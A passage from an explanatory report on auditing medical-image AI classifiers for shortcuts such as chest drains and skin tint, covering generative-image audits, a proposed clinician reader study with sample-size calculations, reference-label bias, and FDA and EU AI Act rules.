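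When Xing and colleagues tried to change only the beam direction, separate classifiers detected the change in 99.6% of images. The classifiers' results for the patient's sex stayed the same in 94.8% of images, but their results for the presence or absence of fluid around the lungs stayed the same in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches must be classifier errors. Even so, an auditor would need to rule out altered disease before attributing a changed score to the beam direction. Xing and colleagues report that the images can be used to detect a shortcut in a classifier and help reduce it.

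### Auditing skin classifiers with dermatologists

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had audited the COVID-19 models, later worked with dermatologists on a more thorough procedure. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

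For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing the two edited versions with each other, instead of comparing one with the original, guards against being misled by changes that the generator makes to every image. They also altered the training so that it didn't reward the generator for changes that didn't affect the classifier.

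Two dermatologists first discarded images with visible flaws. They then viewed the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. They had no fixed list to work from, so they could report differences that nobody had anticipated. The researchers later grouped the descriptions into standard terms.

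The most frequent difference was a darker lesion, a feature that dermatologists use themselves. Other differences included brown spots, hair and the prominence of grooves on the surrounding skin, and a pink tint over the whole picture. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of pairs. A heatmap shows location, so it would probably not have revealed a tint that covers the whole picture, or separated a lesion's colour from its pattern, which occupy the same place.

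DeGrave and colleagues then confirmed the effect of tint without using a generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images by a fixed formula and recorded how the scores changed. DeepDerm, a classifier, scored pinker images as more benign, and the app Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. A colour change is easy to define, but they had no comparably clean way to add or remove most of the other features, so the evidence for those depends on the generated images.

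The procedure takes a lot of work. Each generator took between a week and a month of computing on one graphics card. The dermatologists spent about half an hour on 20 pairs. At that rate, the 192 images used for each of the five classifiers would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours in total. The researchers also needed access to the models. They extracted two from the apps' installation files, but some developers refused to share theirs.

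This method would still miss cues that are rare in the photographs or that a person can't put into words. How often a feature appears in the pairs also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score, because that frequency depends partly on how common the feature is and how easily a dermatologist notices it.

### A clinician who named the shortcut first

In the pneumothorax task described by Zhao and colleagues, a clinician working with an AI coding agent identified chest drains as a likely shortcut before seeing any heatmap. The clinician then required the model to depend less on them.

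The training images had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset that had them. It used the detector's output to balance the training images across the four combinations of disease and drain, and to penalise the model for encoding drains. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained without these measures.

- The partial correlation between drains and pneumothorax, their measure of the model's dependence on drains, fell from 0.53 to 0.07.
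- The share of false alarms that occurred on images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%. If drains played no role, it would be about 16%.
- The share of missed cases attributed to the absence of a drain fell from 84% to 32%. By Pedersen and colleagues' count, about 37% of the pneumothorax images in the same NIH test set have no drain.
- The AUC on images without drains rose from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya, from 0.817 to 0.861 on one public collection, and from 0.873 to 0.963 on another.

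The subgroup and external tests together are convincing evidence that the first model depended on drains. The results are less precise than they look because nobody checked the drain labels by hand. The detector was 97.1% accurate, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the labels used to measure this cover only images with pneumothorax. The false-alarm figures depend on disease-free images, where the detector's accuracy is unknown.

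The 16% expected by chance should equal the share of disease-free images with a drain. But Pedersen and colleagues, using a different detector trained on the same public labels, found drains in 46% of the disease-free images in that NIH test set. At least one of the detectors must be badly wrong. A radiologist could find out which by labelling a few hundred of these images.

Some of the improvement on drain-free images may also come from general techniques the agent used against overfitting, rather than from ignoring drains. The new model has a gap in the opposite direction, detecting 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain but only 55% in patients with one. Perhaps treatment has made those pneumothoraces smaller, or the training overcorrected. The agent's user guide warns that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain.

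### What clinicians contribute

Clinicians contribute to these tests mainly by suggesting what to test. The clinician in Zhao and colleagues' study did this from knowledge of how a ward works, with almost no effort. The radiologist in Cohen and colleagues' study did it after viewing many predictions, and the dermatologists did it by describing pairs of images. Once someone has suggested a drain as a possible shortcut, others can do much of the remaining work, such as labelling the images.

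Clinicians also check whether an edited image is a fair test. RoentMod's readers identified how often the editor enlarged the heart. Without that check, a model that correctly reported an enlarged heart could have been counted as relying on a shortcut.

Clinicians are also needed to judge whether a feature is medically relevant, which isn't always clear-cut. A pink tint from the camera has no bearing on melanoma. Brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect sun exposure, a real risk factor, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them. Hair is even harder to judge. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author of the skin audit, suggests that a classifier might link hair to melanoma if many melanomas in its training images were on hairy skin. In the audit, hair usually made close-up images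 taken through a dermatoscope look more benign, possibly because it served as a clue to where on the body the lesion was.

Clinical knowledge helps less with features that have no familiar meaning. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a similar image generator to chest X-ray models that predict a patient's race. This ability surprised researchers because radiologists don't know of any sign of race in a chest X-ray. Clinicians therefore can't name the cue in advance and may not recognise it in an edited image.

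A visible difference can have more than one cause. The dermatologists often noticed darker surrounding skin in the versions that were classified as malignant. The generator might have been reproducing darker skin or poorer lighting, and it was impossible to tell which from the pictures alone. Finding out would require a subgroup test on photographs taken under the same lighting, with skin tone recorded.

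## Running an audit and a reader study that can answer the question

A hospital considering buying a pneumothorax model can combine these tests into an audit. The procedure below isn't an official standard. Reviewers use heatmaps to think of shortcuts the model might be taking, and use the other tests to decide whether it is fit for use.

1. Clinicians list candidate shortcuts. Ward doctors and nurses know which treatments are visible on an image, radiographers know the scanners and markers, and radiologists know what else tends to accompany the disease. The vendor states how often each candidate appeared with and without the disease in the training images.
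2. Radiologists label the disease on the hospital's own images, and other staff label the candidates. Drains don't need a specialist, as the two data science students who labelled them in CheXpert showed.
3. A data scientist who doesn't work for the vendor measures the model's sensitivity and specificity in each subgroup, at the threshold the hospital will use. If the vendor trained the model elsewhere, this is also an external test.
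4. The data scientist makes heatmaps for several hundred images, including ones the model got right, and groups those with colour in similar places. Clinicians look for anything the images in a group share, such as a marker, and add it to the list. Each new candidate goes back to step 2.
5. The data scientist adds or removes the suspected object in copies of the images, and a radiologist checks that nothing else has changed.
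6. A committee with the authority to refuse the purchase decides whether to release the model, restrict its use, return it to the vendor or reject it. The committee records the software version, the result for every candidate, and the candidates that nobody could test.
7. The data scientist repeats the tests whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes its scanners or workflow.

The hospital should not share its test images with the vendor, who could tune the model to them. If the vendor won't give access to the model's internals, the data scientist can still make occlusion maps, which need only the model's scores. A heatmap built into the product needs testing like any other. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a review of radiology research from 2016 to 2021 in which 179 studies used explanations and only one formally measured their quality.

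### Results that should stop a release

The committee should set its minimum standards before it sees any results. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 80% in patients without a drain (an invented figure), and the model detects 68 of 80 such cases, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the minimum and the model hasn't passed. With the same 85% sensitivity in 300 cases, the interval would be about 81% to 89%, and the model would pass.

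A hospital with too few untreated cases can pool its images with those of other hospitals. It could also use the model only for the kinds of patients on whom it passed the audit. For a pneumothorax model, though, these would mainly be patients with drains, and the hospital would have little reason to buy it because their doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

A model that fails a subgroup test should not be released, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. It may rely on drains, or untreated cases may be harder to see, but either way the model misses too many untreated cases. The vendor can find out what to fix by editing the images.

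Conversely, a model may pass in every subgroup and still report a pneumothorax when someone has erased the disease from the image and left the drain. If its false alarm rate on these edited images is much higher than usual, and control edits rule out a fault in the editing, the committee should hold the release until the hospital has tested the model on real patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. If there are too few such patients, the committee can restrict the model to patients without drains.

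### Why a suspicious heatmap needs a second test

Reviewers should not pass or fail a model on its heatmaps alone, because most models that look suspicious may be sound, and some that rely on a shortcut may look fine. In an invented example, reviewers look at heatmaps from 100 models, of which 10 rely on a shortcut. They flag 6 of the 10 shortcut models and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so 27 of the 33 flagged models are sound and 4 shortcut models are missed.

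| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut models | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound models | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

Only 6 of the 33 flagged models (18%) are faulty. A hospital that rejected every flagged model would lose 27 sound ones to avoid 6 faulty ones. A flagged model is still three times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one (18% against 6%), so a flag justifies further testing but not rejection.

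A hospital should run subgroup tests for every shortcut on its list, whatever the heatmaps look like. Suppose the subgroup test fails 90% of shortcut models and 5% of sound ones, whether or not reviewers have flagged them. Testing all 100 models would catch nine of the 10 faulty ones. Testing only the 33 flagged models would take less work but catch only five or six, because the reviewers had already let four through. Heatmaps are useful for shortcuts that are not on the list.

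### A reader study with sound and faulty models

The 60% and 30% are invented because nobody has measured the real rates among clinicians. The University of Michigan trial tested clinicians but didn't ask them to judge the model, and the people who judged models in the dog-breed experiments weren't clinicians. An experiment that asked clinicians to judge a model could answer the question directly.

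The study would need perhaps 20 models for the same task, half of which rely on a shortcut. The shortcuts should include small objects such as tokens, objects beside the disease such as drains, and diffuse cues such as scanner noise. Some models should rely on the shortcut only partly, as real ones often do. The researchers would use subgroup tests and edited images to confirm which models rely on a shortcut. They would also choose sound and faulty models with similar overall accuracy, so that readers couldn't tell them apart by counting mistakes.

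For each model, a reader would see 20 images with the model's predictions and the correct answers, much as an auditor would. At 15 seconds per image, 20 models would take 100 minutes. The researchers would randomly assign readers to one of four groups:

| | Not told about shortcuts | Told which kinds of shortcut to look for |
|---|---|---|
| **Without heatmaps** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **With heatmaps** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

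After reviewing each model, readers would decide whether to release it, rate their confidence in that decision, and write down anything the model seemed to be using that it shouldn't. These responses would give four scores.

- Hits are the share of shortcut models that readers reject.
- False alarms are the share of sound models that readers reject. If heatmaps raised hits from 30% to 50% and false alarms from 10% to 30%, they would have made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart.
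- Naming the cue is the share of shortcut models for which a reader identifies the right feature. Someone who doesn't know the reader's group should mark these answers. A reader who rejects a model for the wrong reason can't tell the vendor what to fix.
- Confidence needs separate averages for right and wrong decisions.

A fifth group could see heatmaps from an untrained network. These would take as long to look at as real ones but contain no information about what the model had learned. If this group did as well as the readers with real heatmaps, the benefit would come from looking at the images for longer.

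The result would apply to auditors. Studying the point of care would require a second version in which clinicians diagnose one patient at a time and then say whether they suspect the model.

### How many readers it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in hits from 30% without heatmaps to 50% with them. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

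n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive result at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise of this size at 80%. This gives (1.358 + 0.570)² ÷ 0.04, or about 93 judgements.

Judgements by the same reader aren't independent, because some people reject models more readily than others. If each reader judges m shortcut models and any two of those judgements have correlation ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. With 10 models and an assumed correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 177 per group. Each group therefore needs 18 readers, for a total of 72 across the four groups.

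These readers would also judge the 10 sound models, so the study could make a better comparison by testing whether heatmaps widen the gap between hit and false-alarm rates. If the correlation arises only because some readers are more suspicious of every model, subtracting each reader's false-alarm rate from their hit rate cancels it, and 18 readers per group are still about enough to detect a 20-point widening. If it arises because some readers are better at finding shortcuts, the study would need nearly twice as many readers.

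Adding readers can't make up for testing too few models, or models that all rely on the same shortcut. Ten models that all relied on the same metal token, for example, would show only whether heatmaps reveal that token.

The study would need fewer readers if everyone worked both with and without heatmaps, but it would be hard to undo what they learned from the heatmaps. Someone who has seen a heatmap highlight drains will look for drains afterwards. The Nottingham eye-tracking study, as reported by AuntMinnie, had a related problem. Its 10 readers all read the mammograms without AI first, then with it six weeks later. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the cases where the AI raised a false alarm. As in the Milan study, practice might explain the increase.

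### When the reference labels are wrong

A reader study's results also depend on which labels define a correct answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same decisions against two sets of labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The AI display included a prediction, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap, so the study doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect.

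One set of labels came from the public collection that supplied the X-rays, as did the labels used to train the model. For the other set, a radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's output. They then discussed their disagreements and graded 23 of the 50 images as borderline.

With the original labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant increase. With the panel's labels and without the borderline images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not significant in the main analysis.

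That contrast overstates the difference. The odds ratios for a correct answer with AI were close, at 1.23 and 1.16, and the original labels gave 1.14 on the 27 clear images. The apparent benefit shrank mainly because the borderline images were excluded. With the original labels, seeing the AI's output raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the borderline images and by only 2.5 on the others. A fairer comparison keeps all 50 images, and its odds ratio was 1.02 if the borderline images counted as healthy and 1.11 if they counted as diseased, neither of which was significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the AI steering students towards the original labels on images that experts couldn't classify.

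The panel's labels may be wrong. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The choice of labels also changed the measured overreliance. With the original labels, students followed wrong advice in 15.6% of decisions. Leaving out the borderline images reduced this to 11.4%, and using the panel's labels for the rest reduced it to 7.8%. The last reduction depended on five images that were originally labeled healthy but that the panel labeled diseased. The AI had classified three of them as diseased, so 101 decisions to follow it no longer counted as errors. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions that had counted as correct became overreliance.

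An audit for shortcuts is vulnerable to the same kind of shared mistake. Suppose a radiology report mentions a pneumothorax that has since healed, and labelling software wrongly marks the X-ray as positive. A chest drain is still in place, so a model that relies on drains predicts a pneumothorax, and the audit counts this false alarm as correct. The wrong label also removes the X-ray from the few images with a drain but no pneumothorax, where it would have counted against the model.

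At least two radiologists should label the test images independently, without seeing the model's output, and the researchers should decide in advance how to score borderline cases. In the proposed reader study, hits and false alarms depend on how the researchers built and tested each model, but faulty image labels could still mislead the readers, who see these labels beside the predictions.

In Baltay and colleagues' study, 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session. At that rate, a two-session study would have to recruit 96 clinicians to finish with 72.

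### Rules for clinicians who use the model

An audit can miss a shortcut, so a hospital also needs rules for everyday use. The simplest is for clinicians to record their own reading before they open the AI's output, although there is only weak evidence that this reduces overreliance.

The rule is practical in a busy service. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening in which readers viewed each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the group with standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half with AI. The trial doesn't show that reading first caused the better detection, because every reader in the AI group followed the same order and the AI also decided which mammograms got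 a second reader.

Conti and colleagues also recommend training and standard workflows. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who advises particular care with residents because automation bias could affect how they learn. A general warning changed little in the dog-breed experiment, so training should probably go further. Clinicians could practise on a model that relies on drains, see that many of its heatmaps look normal, and get feedback when they follow its errors. Nobody appears to have tested such a course on shortcuts, but the told groups in the proposed study would give a first estimate of how much instruction can help.

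A clinician who sees a heatmap highlight a drain also needs someone to report it to. A named person who collects these reports can notice when the same problem recurs and ask for a subgroup test.

### What the FDA expects

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, describes how the agency applies the exemption. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Adding a heatmap to an imaging model therefore doesn't exempt the model from FDA oversight.

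The FDA's expectations about explanation are mostly non-binding. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles in 2021 that encourage developers to report performance across subgroups. Further principles in 2024 cover a device's limitations and, where appropriate, how its algorithm works. In its list of planned device guidance, the FDA gives only B-list priority to the final versions of two relevant documents, one on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and the other on how people use devices (human factors).

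FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A hospital may therefore end up using a different model from the one it audited, so its contract should require notice of every update and enough time to repeat the tests.

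### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires vendors to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the closest the article comes to requiring that people catch shortcuts. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help overseers interpret the output, so it doesn't require a heatmap. Its requirement on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, which is easier to achieve than resistance to it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision doesn't apply to medical devices.

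The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also changed several other rules that matter to a hospital:

- A system already on the market by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a model in 2029 that Article 14 doesn't cover.
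- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit the AI Act's duties in those areas, including human oversight.
- Hospitals that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This duty already applies.
- Hospitals may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect harmful bias if other data won't do and they meet strict safeguards. This could make some subgroup tests possible, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run them.

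Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).
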